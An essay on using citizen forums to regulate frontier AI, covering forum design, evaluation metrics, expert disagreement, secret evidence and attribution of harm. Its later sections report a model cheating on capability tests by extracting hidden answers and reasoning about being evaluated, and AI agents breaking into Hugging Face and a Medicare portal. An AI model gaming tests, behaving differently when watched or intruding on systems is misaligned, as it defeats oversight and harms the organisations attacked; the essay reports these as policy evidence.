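Delaying a decision can easily cost more than running the forum. Even at the French cost per member, South Korea's forum of 471 people would have cost around €17 million, less than a quarter of what the reactors' operator expected to spend maintaining the idle site. If a model would earn a developer $1 billion a year, a ten-week delay would hold up about $190 million of revenue, although some customers would still buy afterwards. A developer therefore has more reason to object to a forum's length than to its price. A levy on all large developers could pay for the forum without letting any one of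 them choose the organiser.

### A specimen design for a restricted release

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may extend a model's advanced hacking functions from a small group of testers to 500 hospitals, banks and utilities to test their own defences. An independent organiser invites 20,000 households and uses a public lottery to draw 100 members and 20 alternates, with quotas for age, gender, education, region and opinion on the pace of AI. The question is "On what conditions, if any, may the company extend access for the next 12 months, and what should end that access early?" If the forum reaches no verdict, only the existing testers keep access. An oversight group of people with opposed views approves the briefing and most of the witnesses, and members choose the rest. Members read the briefing alone, then meet for four weekends over ten weeks at mixed tables of eight,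 with human facilitators and a new seating plan each weekend. Software provides only transcripts and translation. Members first vote on each condition, then hold a secret ballot between wider access on those conditions and no change. Wider access needs 60 votes, and any ten members can publish a dissent. At Climate Assembly UK's cost per member, the forum would cost about £480,000, excluding alternates and technical advisers. The 60-vote rule favours caution, so a hospital that could have used the model to find a weakness may have to wait. The regulator should tell members this before they vote.

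## How can one tell whether a forum did its job?

A regulator could follow a good design and still get a poor verdict, because facilitators may rush a discussion or members may misunderstand the evidence. An evaluator can examine how the organisers ran the forum, how well the members reasoned, and how the forum affected its participants and policy. Success in one of these does not guarantee success in the others, since members of a well-run forum can reason badly and a government can ignore a forum whose members reasoned well.

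### Who should evaluate, and what

The OECD's *Evaluation Guidelines for Representative Deliberative Processes* (2021) set a minimum standard. Evaluators start with the design, asking whether the purpose was clear, the question neutral and the membership representative. They then look at the deliberation, including the facilitation, the range of evidence and whether members were free to decide for themselves. Finally, they look at what the sponsor did with the recommendations. Some of this is desk work, such as comparing the members with census figures, but evaluators have to sit in on the small groups or listen to recordings to find out whether a few people dominated them.

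The OECD recommends that forums lasting four days or more have independent evaluators, with no stake in the policy and no part in designing or running the forum. An earlier OECD review found that the most common form of evaluation was feedback from members, used in 67 per cent of forums, while 17 per cent had an academic analysis and only 7 per cent an independent evaluation. Members know whether a facilitator cut them short, but most are attending their first forum and have nothing to compare it with. They also cannot report on witnesses the organisers never invited.

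For a forum on AI, evaluators should also be independent of the developer and its competitors. They could be paid as they were in Ireland, where the prime minister's department funded the research on the Citizens' Assembly but the Irish Research Council ran the competition for the contract. Evaluators also need to start before the forum does, because they can't survey members' initial opinions once the briefings have begun.

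### The Discourse Quality Index

One way to assess reasoning is to score what people say. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index for this purpose. The index is based on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could accept its consequences, and that people should find such rules by exchanging reasons.

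Coders divide a transcript into speeches and keep only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what someone should or should not do. Two coders then score each speech separately on seven features.

| Feature | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | An interruption disrupts the speaker | The speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | No reason | At least two complete arguments |
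| Content of justification | Appeals to a group's interests | Appeals to the common good |
| Respect for groups | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
| Respect for others' demands | Only negative remarks | At least one positive remark |
| Respect for counterarguments | The speaker ignores them | The speaker acknowledges their value |
| Constructive politics | The speaker holds to a position | The speaker offers a relevant compromise |

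A member who says only "don't release this model" scores 0 out of 3 for level of justification. Adding "because it can find software flaws" would probably raise the score only to 1, since the member hasn't explained why that counts against release. Explaining that attackers would exploit the flaws before hospitals could repair them completes the argument and raises the score to 2. A second complete argument raises it to 3. The coders then compare their scores, settle disagreements and add up the scores for features that tend to rise and fall together.

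Steenbergen and colleagues tried the index on a 1998 House of Commons debate about women's issues. Two of the index's creators coded 56 speeches and agreed on 91.5 per cent of their 504 judgements. Excluding the three items on which every speech received the same code (nobody offered a compromise, for example), they agreed 87 per cent of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 73 per cent, on the level of justification, the feature closest to what most people mean by reasoning.

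Researchers have since used the index on citizen forums. At Europolis, a Europe-wide deliberative poll, the least educated participants, particularly those from Europe's periphery, scored lowest for deliberative skill. This may be a real inequality, but the scoring rules could exaggerate it. A speaker who supports a conclusion only with illustrations earns 1 for justification, so a nurse who described a cyberattack on her ward could score lower than a lobbyist with a well-structured argument.

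The index also cannot detect insincerity, because coders cannot know what speakers really think, and it ignores tone of voice. An argument from false premises can earn full marks if its steps connect. Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, who created the index, later admitted in *Conclusion and research outlook* (2009) that agreement between coders does not prove that the index measures deliberation. Bächtiger and Lindell note that research has produced no threshold separating high from low deliberative quality, so an evaluator can say that one discussion scored higher than another but not that either was good enough.

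### The Deliberative Reason Index

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) measures reasoning by its results. Its Deliberative Reason Index compares how much people agree on the beliefs and values that bear on an issue with how much they agree on what to do. If they have reasoned well, the two levels of agreement should be similar.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Each member privately ranks 20 to 40 statements about the issue, from most agree to most disagree, and then ranks a handful of policy options.
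2. For every pair of members, researchers calculate how closely the two rankings of statements correlate (c) and how closely the two rankings of options correlate (p).
3. They measure how far the pair is from perfect consistency, where c equals p. The distance is |c − p| / √2.
4. They combine the distances for all the pairs into a score for the group. A score near 0 resembles random answers, and higher scores mean greater consistency.

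Suppose two members have similar views about a model's risks and benefits (c = 0.8) but rank the options for releasing it very differently (p = 0.2). Their distance is 0.42. If their views were as dissimilar as their rankings (c = p = 0.2), their distance would be 0. Because a smaller distance gives a higher score, members can score well while still disagreeing.

In one Australian case, 12 jurors considered what to do about a rough road through the Daintree rainforest, with options ranging from laying bitumen to closing the road. Before deliberating, they agreed much more about the considerations than about the options. Their score was −0.07, and it rose to 0.49 afterwards. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute the low starting score to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests, which had divided people who shared many concerns.

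The score rose in 16 of the 19 forums studied, by about 0.11 on average after allowing for differences between forums. The most helpful design feature was preparing members to work as a group, particularly by having them write their own rules for discussion. Longer forums did not do better. On complex issues, forums with more influence over policy tended to improve less, though the difference was clear only between the most and least influential. The same could happen in any forum on frontier AI, where the subject would be complex and the stakes high, because members who expect to affect the result may start bargaining over it.

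The index also has limitations. Researchers choose the statements, and if they leave out a crucial consideration, the index cannot detect that participants failed to weigh it. Scores from different questionnaires are not strictly comparable. The analysis covered 387 of the 722 people who deliberated, all in Western countries, and those who did not complete the surveys may have reasoned differently. Scores can also rise because dissenters leave. In one forum, the firmest climate sceptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were present, then walked out when they realised they would not prevail, and the group's score improved. By design, the index does not assess the content of a verdict. Members who all wrongly believed that a model could not copy itself could still reason from that belief with perfect consistency.

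### Why a control group is needed

Suppose support for mandatory approval of new frontier models rises from 50 to 62 per cent among a forum's participants. If a serious cyberattack was in the news during the same weeks, some of them might have changed their minds anyway. A control group consists of similar people who answer the same questions at the same times but do not take part. If their support rises from 50 to 55 per cent, the estimated effect of the forum is:

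(62 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 7 percentage points

With about 200 participants and 270 controls, roughly the size of the national samples in the October 2025 poll by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, this estimate is imprecise. The simplest approach assumes that both groups really did start level and compares only their final answers. The standard error of the difference is then:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 270) ≈ 0.046

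The standard error is 4.6 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −2 to +16. The forum could have had no effect, or one more than twice the estimated seven points. Researchers would need about 775 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of seven points.

Surveying the same people twice can reduce the uncertainty, because those who don't change their minds add little noise. Suppose 16 per cent of participants switched to supporting approval and 4 per cent switched away from it, compared with 10 and 5 per cent of controls. The interval would narrow to between about −0.5 and +14.5 percentage points, which still just includes zero. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because participants influence one another and their answers are therefore not independent.

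The controls also have to resemble the participants. People who volunteer for a forum may react to the news differently than people who would never attend one. The best method is to divide the volunteers by lot into participants and controls. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes* used the random selection for Lisbon's citizens' assembly. It found that two full days of participation increased people's political knowledge and their "external efficacy", the belief that government responds to citizens.

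Dropouts can make opinion appear to shift when nobody has changed their mind. If 200 participants are evenly split on mandatory approval and 20 opponents leave, support among the remaining 180 rises from 50 to 56 per cent. Evaluators should therefore also survey the people who leave.

### Would another panel agree?

Even a well-measured change of opinion does not show that different citizens would have reached the same verdict. The direct test is to put the same question to several panels that work separately, but exact repetitions seem to be rare. In Uppsala Speaks, one of the studies Niemeyer and colleagues analysed, two Swedish groups deliberated on the same topic while a control group only filled in the questionnaires. Reasoning scores rose in both deliberating groups but not among the controls. However, the researchers deliberately gave one group extra group building and mindfulness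 training, so any difference between the two could have come from the preparation. The Stanford lab's poll put the same proposals to a national sample and a Colorado one, but Coloradans might have different views from the country as a whole.

Some disagreement between panels is normal. If 60 per cent of an informed public supported a restriction and two panels of 50 were selected at random, there would be about an 18 per cent chance that only one panel had a majority in favour. With panels of 100, the chance would be about 5 per cent.

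Agreement between panels is reassuring only if they did not share a source of error. Ten panels that read the same slanted briefing may all reach the same wrong conclusion. A more informative test would give two panels the same question and select their members the same way, but have rival organisers prepare the evidence for each. If each panel had 100 members, a gap of more than about 14 percentage points between their results would be hard to explain by chance. Evaluators could then compare the two briefings to look for the cause.

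### Effects on participants and policy

Most research on what forums achieve concerns the people who attend them. In a 2024 meta-analysis in the *European Journal of Political Research*, Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs combined 100 studies, published between 1980 and 2020, of forums and other democratic innovations. They found that deliberative forums were associated with improvements in participants' political efficacy and reasoning skills, among other gains. Participatory processes without a deliberative forum appeared to improve political attitudes and knowledge but not "internal efficacy", people's confidence in their ability to take part in politics. Referendums and citizens' initiatives appeared to improve knowledge and internal efficacy. Theuwis and colleagues call the results for these other processes preliminary because few studies exist.

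How long the gains last is less clear. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, a systematic review, notes that researchers have usually surveyed members just before and just after a forum. It also finds only tentative evidence for most effects on the wider public. Even if the gains last, a forum could leave its members more knowledgeable and confident and still give a regulator bad advice about a model.

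Effects on policy are harder to establish because governments sometimes adopt recommendations that match what they already planned to do. Counting adopted recommendations would therefore exaggerate the forum's influence. To guard against this, the sponsor can write down its intended decision before the forum starts and give it to the evaluators under seal. The evaluators can open it after the sponsor responds and see what, if anything, changed.

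### Agreement and satisfaction

Members may agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In 2004, British Columbia's citizens' assembly on electoral reform had to draft a referendum question. Towards the end, members came under pressure to join a consensus because a united assembly would have more influence on the vote. Such agreement reflects tactics as well as judgement about electoral systems. Members of a forum on AI could feel the same pressure if they thought a divided verdict would let a company do as it liked.

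Participants' satisfaction is equally weak evidence of a sound verdict. People enjoy being listened to, and a friendly facilitator and a well-presented briefing will please them even if the briefing is inaccurate. Low satisfaction is more informative, since it can point to bullying or a rushed ending. A better way to check the verdict is to list the factual claims it depends on and have specialists who disagree about the policy examine each one. If the members relied on a safeguard that specialists on both sides agree does not work, the verdict is unsound even if it was unanimous. This check can show whether the members understood what they were choosing, but not whether they chose the right level of risk.

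### Detecting manipulation by the organiser

An evaluator can test a forum against the OECD guidelines, which require a neutral question, open selection of evidence and no outside interference. The guidelines also say members should decide the final wording of their recommendations and be free to add a minority report.

| What an organiser might do | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Word the question to favour one answer | Put rival wordings to random halves of a survey sample and compare the answers |
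| Slant the briefing | Have a separate group read it without meeting, and ask opponents of the plan what it omits |
| Pick convenient witnesses | Publish the full list of candidates, who rejected each one and why |
| Steer the small groups | Assign facilitators to tables by lot and compare changes of opinion |
| Rewrite the conclusions | Compare members' drafts with the published text and ask members privately about any changes |
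| Conceal dissent | Compare the secret ballot with the report and check that dissenters could publish their reasons |

A positive result is a reason to investigate, not proof of manipulation. If people who only read the briefing move sharply towards the organiser's preferred option, the briefing may be slanted, or they may have learned something true and important from it. The facilitator test would miss small effects. If one facilitator led 24 of 96 members, the gap between those members' final answers and everyone else's would have to reach about 23 points to stand out from chance. If repeated surveys, like those in South Korea, show that most of a change followed a single presentation, evaluators know which presentation to check.

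The two reasoning indices detect this kind of interference poorly, because participants can discuss a slanted briefing respectfully and give complete arguments based on it. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that a framework from experts is unlikely to explain higher scores when members hear diverse perspectives, but a manipulative organiser would try to keep those perspectives out. Evaluators therefore need to see the organiser's correspondence with the sponsor and any evidence that members were not given. They should also record what reaches members outside the forum, such as the government publicity that made South Australia's jurors suspicious.

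## What changes when the risk is hard to observe?

Even an honest organiser can show members only the evidence that others provide. Cambridge's review board could read a laboratory's plans and ask what each door was for. But a forum on an unreleased AI model would depend on records the developer controls, tests that even the testers distrust, and experts who disagree about a disaster that has never happened.

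### Evidence inside the companies

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. An estimate based only on released models would have understated the change.

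Insurers can price house fires from past losses, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that most worries experts. Even a long safe record would not show that the risk is small. Suppose companies had released 100 frontier models without a disaster. If each release had carried a 3 per cent chance of one, 100 safe releases in a row would still happen about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the record could not confidently exclude a risk of that size. This calculation applies to the next model only if it is no more dangerous than the earlier ones.

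### Three readings of one test

METR's best-known test gives AI models software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. The method needs tasks that the model fails, and these have become scarce. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. Five take at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for its time horizon.

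When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
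| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts the test |

An opponent of restricting the model could cite the first row, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as roughly on a par with Claude Opus 4.6, a model already on the market. A supporter could cite the last row, nearly seven working weeks. Both would be quoting METR accurately. Which row is more relevant depends on what the forum wants to know. Cheating is weak evidence of whether a model can finish a long project honestly, but for someone worried about a model breaking out of its restrictions, finding a hole in the test demonstrates the dangerous skill.

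METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. The inference seems reasonable, but the outside check relied partly on the company's own numbers.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported results from a newer version of the test, which include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse where success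 is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful, although the best designs had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

Figures from real work are lower again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. METR, by contrast, credited the best models with tasks that would take a person a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation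 from METR's findings at Anthropic, AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year. Both may be partly right if progress is very fast on tasks that a computer can check and slower on others. A time horizon measures only ability, so members would still need a risk model.

Better tests would not solve this problem if models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, meaning that it would try to evade its developer's controls. If nine in ten safe models pass a test for this but only one in ten dangerous models does, a pass lowers the probability to about 0.6 per cent. If dangerous models detect the test and also pass nine times in ten, a pass leaves the probability at 5 per cent. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving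 openly, and wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

### Which expert should a layperson believe?

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested looking at how well each answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what independent authorities think of each one's competence, whether either has interests or biases, and how often each has been right. He thought track records were especially useful, because a layperson who cannot predict an eclipse can still see whether it happened on the day the astronomer named.

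Members cannot check a forecast of AI catastrophe as they could check a forecast of an eclipse, but organisers could examine witnesses' forecasts about smaller matters. For example, thezvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up Anthropic's progress this year by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Publishing such forecasts beside the results would help members judge witnesses, but only to a limited extent, because someone can foresee how quickly models learn to write software and still be wrong about whether this leads to disaster.

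Elizabeth Anderson was more optimistic in 2011. She argued that people with an ordinary education can assess scientific testimony by checking a speaker's qualifications, honesty and willingness to answer criticism, and whether specialists have reached a consensus. On climate change, her main case, these checks all favour the same side, but on AI they conflict. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI, and the people who know the models best often have the most to gain from them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, has seen evidence that no university professor has, but he also had a large stake in a company preparing to go public. Anderson's checks would still help members discount a witness who has no relevant knowledge or a history of deception, but would not help them choose between two honest specialists who put the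 chance of a disaster at 0.1 and 5 per cent.

Members of real forums do not seem to follow whichever expert speaks first. In March 2021 a Finnish online forum discussed measures against COVID-19, and Mikko Leino and colleagues found that neither the experts' fields nor the order in which members heard them had a systematic effect on members' views. But the evidence as a whole can matter a great deal. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied the jury on the road through the Daintree rainforest and found that most of the change in jurors' attitudes came during the information stage, before formal discussion. If every witness made the same mistake, discussion afterwards might do little to correct it.

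Having opposing witnesses write a joint page on exactly where they disagree would be more useful than having members spend most of their time trying to pick the better expert. The witnesses might agree that a model can find software flaws and disagree only about how fast hospitals will fix them. Members could then question a hospital's engineers, who have a track record of making such fixes.

### What kind of not knowing?

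Andy Stirling, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, sorts incomplete knowledge by whether people can define the possible outcomes and whether they have a sound basis for estimating their probabilities. The examples and questions below apply his categories to AI.

| Condition | Outcomes | Probabilities | Example | Question for a forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Well defined | Well founded | A system already in use makes errors at a measured rate | What rate is acceptable? |
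| Uncertainty | Well defined | No sound basis | A new model helps attackers to shut down a power grid | How cautious should the decision be when estimates differ? |
| Ambiguity | People disagree about what counts as harm or benefit | May be well founded | A model will make translation cheap and put translators out of work | Which gains and losses matter, and how much? |
| Ignorance | Some that nobody has thought of | None for those outcomes | Agents behave in a way that no tester imagined | Who must keep watch, and can the decision be undone? |

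Asking for a numerical risk threshold works best in the first row, because when probabilities have no sound basis, the analysts' choice of estimate can decide the case. Citizen deliberation is best suited to ambiguity, where the dispute is about values. Members have the least to discuss under ignorance, but they can still prefer a small release that a company can reverse over a large one that it can't.

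One decision can involve all four conditions. A model's error rate in customer service may be well known while nobody can say what it would do with access to a bank's network. Stirling recommends that experts give "plural and conditional" advice, explaining how their conclusions change under different reasonable assumptions. METR set a good example with GPT-5.6 Sol by publishing all three estimates and the scoring rule behind each.

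### Deciding while the experts disagree

Suppose that restricting a model costs 10 units, counting lost benefits to users as well as lost revenue, and that the restriction would certainly prevent a disaster costing 1,000 units. If a release would cause the disaster with probability p, the expected loss from release is 1,000p. Restriction pays when:

1,000p > 10, or p > 1%

Five experts estimate p at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 5 per cent. Members cannot show which expert is right, so their verdict depends on how they handle the disagreement.

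| Rule | Probability used | Expected loss from release | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate (median) | 0.5% | 5 | Release |
| Average estimate (mean) | 1.34% | 13.4 | Restrict |
| Worst credible estimate | 5% | 50 | Restrict |
| Worst credible estimate, without the fifth expert | 0.9% | 9 | Release |

Using the middle estimate prevents a single extreme witness from swaying the result, but this is a weakness if that witness has seen something the others missed, as people inside a company may have. "The middle" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the median or the mean, which lead to opposite decisions here. The mean is better for someone who gives every expert equal weight and wants to minimise the expected loss, because four reassuring estimates do not offset a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units.

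Using the worst credible estimate protects against that kind of oversight, but it shifts the argument to whose estimates are credible. In the example, excluding one person reverses the verdict. Both camps would know this, so they would attack or defend that person's reputation when they should be discussing the model. The argument could also continue indefinitely, because someone can usually find another qualified person with a worse estimate.

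A forum can instead restrict the model until specified evidence appears. Suppose the 10 units are the loss from a year's restriction, after which better defences would make the release safe, and that the delay for a three-month test would mean a loss of 2.5 units. If the test always identified a dangerous model and never raised a false alarm, the expected loss at the mean estimate would be about 2.6 units, compared with 10 for waiting a year and 13.4 for releasing at once. But if dangerous models passed the test half the time, the expected loss would rise to about 9.3, only slightly less than for waiting the whole year.

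This rule gives the company, which holds the evidence and wants the release, a reason to produce that evidence. It works well when research can reduce the uncertainty, but if no test could supply the evidence, the restriction becomes a permanent ban that nobody voted for. Members should therefore say what result would count, who must confirm it, and when a forum will reconsider if the result never comes. They should also choose their rule before they hear the estimates, so that they cannot pick the rule that gives the verdict they already wanted.

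The mean estimate seems a sensible starting point if a company can reverse a release. If it cannot, restricting the release until evidence appears is easier to defend, provided that somebody can run a useful test.

### Objections to precaution

The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a version of the precautionary principle under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions call for restriction whenever serious harm is possible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that these would forbid every course of action, because restrictions can cause serious harm too.

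Suppose, in the example, that a credible expert thinks restriction itself has a 5 per cent chance of leading to an equally large disaster, because hospitals could not use the model to find flaws in their software before attackers did. Members who apply the worst credible estimate to both options then face an expected loss of 60 units from restriction (10 + 50) and 50 from release. A forum that considers worst cases only for release is therefore biased towards restriction.

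Forgone benefits can include lives. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan stopped its nuclear power stations and electricity prices rose. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that the higher prices led people to use less energy, and that the resulting extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. But Japan kept reactors shut mainly to prevent another accident, so the relevant comparison is with the deaths a second accident would have caused, which nobody can observe. Restricting an AI model poses the reverse difficulty, because deaths caused by the restriction are hard to observe. A patient who dies because researchers lacked a useful tool will probably never know that this was the reason, and will not appear as a witness in the deliberation.

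Defenders of precaution reply that false alarms are rarer than critics think. In a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms and judged only four to be genuine. This is evidence against the claim that regulators constantly act against dangers that do not exist. It is weaker evidence of how often a justified restriction was too strict or lasted too long. Researchers also have less reason to find out whether a product was harmless once it is off the market.

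In a 2006 article, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle, that people should focus on the worst outcome only when they lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face an unacceptable outcome if they are not cautious. Frontier AI may well meet the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. Many people with an untreatable disease would deny that it meets the condition about gains. Whether it does is a value judgement, and a forum could reasonably spend a whole weekend on it.

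### Secret and dangerous evidence

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts an argument by the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball that deliberative regulation is impossible if the public has no idea what companies are building. Citizens need some access to what companies know, but full publication may do harm. Anthropic removed from METR's report most of the evidence METR had found most useful. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the decision by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

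Commercial secrets and dangerous knowledge call for different treatment. If a forum member leaks a trade secret, a court can award the company damages, but it cannot recall leaked instructions for making a pathogen. Members seldom need such instructions, though. To judge whether a model gives dangerous help, they need to know how much training someone would require to follow its advice and how sure the testers are of their findings.

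An independent evaluator can see the material and testify about it, but at present the companies largely control the terms on which evaluators work. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5* (METR, 2026) discloses that METR had ten business days' access for testing and that Anthropic could review and edit the text. METR takes no payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

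The November report had better terms, which let METR publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the report. OpenAI has also begun to allow some form of embedded evaluators, thezvi notes in *AI #197*. For a forum, a regulator should choose the evaluator, let forum members add questions and give the company no veto over the answers. This would answer much of Landemore and Tang's objection to laboratories engaging their own evaluators.

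Evaluators should also report their disagreements. METR's team did not all agree on its findings at Anthropic. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached its own threshold of making two years' progress in one year. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought, after reading the November report, that the company had crossed it. Both could be right, since they may be describing different months. When evaluators serve as witnesses, the public learns the conclusion and who reached it, but has to take the underlying evidence on trust.

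Summaries written by opposed experts keep more of the process public. A specialist who favours the restriction and one who opposes it both read the secret material and write an account that each accepts as fair, with separate paragraphs where they cannot agree. Anyone can then read exactly what the members read. Readers still cannot check what the summary leaves out, but they have some protection because each specialist had a motive to object to misleading omissions. The method fails if the specialists share a blind spot, or if they agree on wording so vague that members learn nothing.

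In a closed session, members see sensitive evidence themselves and question the people who produced it. American courts already let juries see some classified evidence. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can replace such evidence with a summary if the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to mount a defence. Jurors who see the evidence itself do not need security clearances, though the judge may warn them not to disclose it. Ordinary citizens can evidently handle some secrets, but an assembly is larger than a jury. If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 per cent with 12 people and 63 per cent with 100. An organiser could admit only 12 of the 100 members, drawn by lot, and have them report to the rest. The other 88 would then have to defer to the 12, which recreates Lafont's problem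 inside the forum.

Closed sessions reduce publicity the most, because outsiders see neither the evidence nor the questions. This gives citizens less reason to trust the forum to judge on their behalf, and leaves those who disagree with no evidence to dispute. Where secrecy is temporary, for example until a company repairs a flaw that a model found, a fixed publication date can limit the damage. Members could also vote by secret ballot immediately before and after the closed session, with no other business in between, and publish both totals. If support for a restriction moved from 62 to 64 votes out of 100, the public evidence had been enough for most supporters, and outsiders could examine it too. If support moved from 40 to 70, the verdict would rest on material that outsiders could not check, and an elected body would have good reason to inspect that material before acting.

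## What changes when harm is hard to attribute?

An accident shows that a certain kind of harm can happen, but its cause may be unclear. Attribution means establishing which system, actor or decision caused a harm. Members of a forum on AI may not know whose system did the damage. Even if they do, they may be unsure whether keeping that system off the market would have helped. And when a restriction is in force and nothing bad happens, they have to judge whether the restriction is the reason.

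### Whose system was it?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model the attacker had used. It thought the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run.

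OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July and told the public a day later. Other breaches in 2026 took much longer to become public.

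| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the affected organisation knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from an email OpenAI had sent the day before | 24 September |
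| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though Anthropic could not yet reach one of them | 30 July |

A forum that met on the weekend of 18 July would have known that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI could have sent a witness who did not know the company was responsible. If the sponsor had asked whether to restrict open-weight models, members might have voted yes because they guessed wrong about whose agent it was. The restriction would not have affected OpenAI's testing, and it could have hurt Hugging Face, which analysed the attack with an open-weight model because the commercial models it tried first had refused to process the attack records.

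No forum could have considered the Medicare breach before September, because nobody outside OpenAI knew of it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports, from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, at least 29 days before the company emailed the agency that runs the portal. The email went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later. An OpenAI executive agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

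The first official account of an incident may also need correcting. Australian ministers said in September that the agent's dealings with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The documents released in November describe an unsuccessful attempt to get non-public data from one of them.

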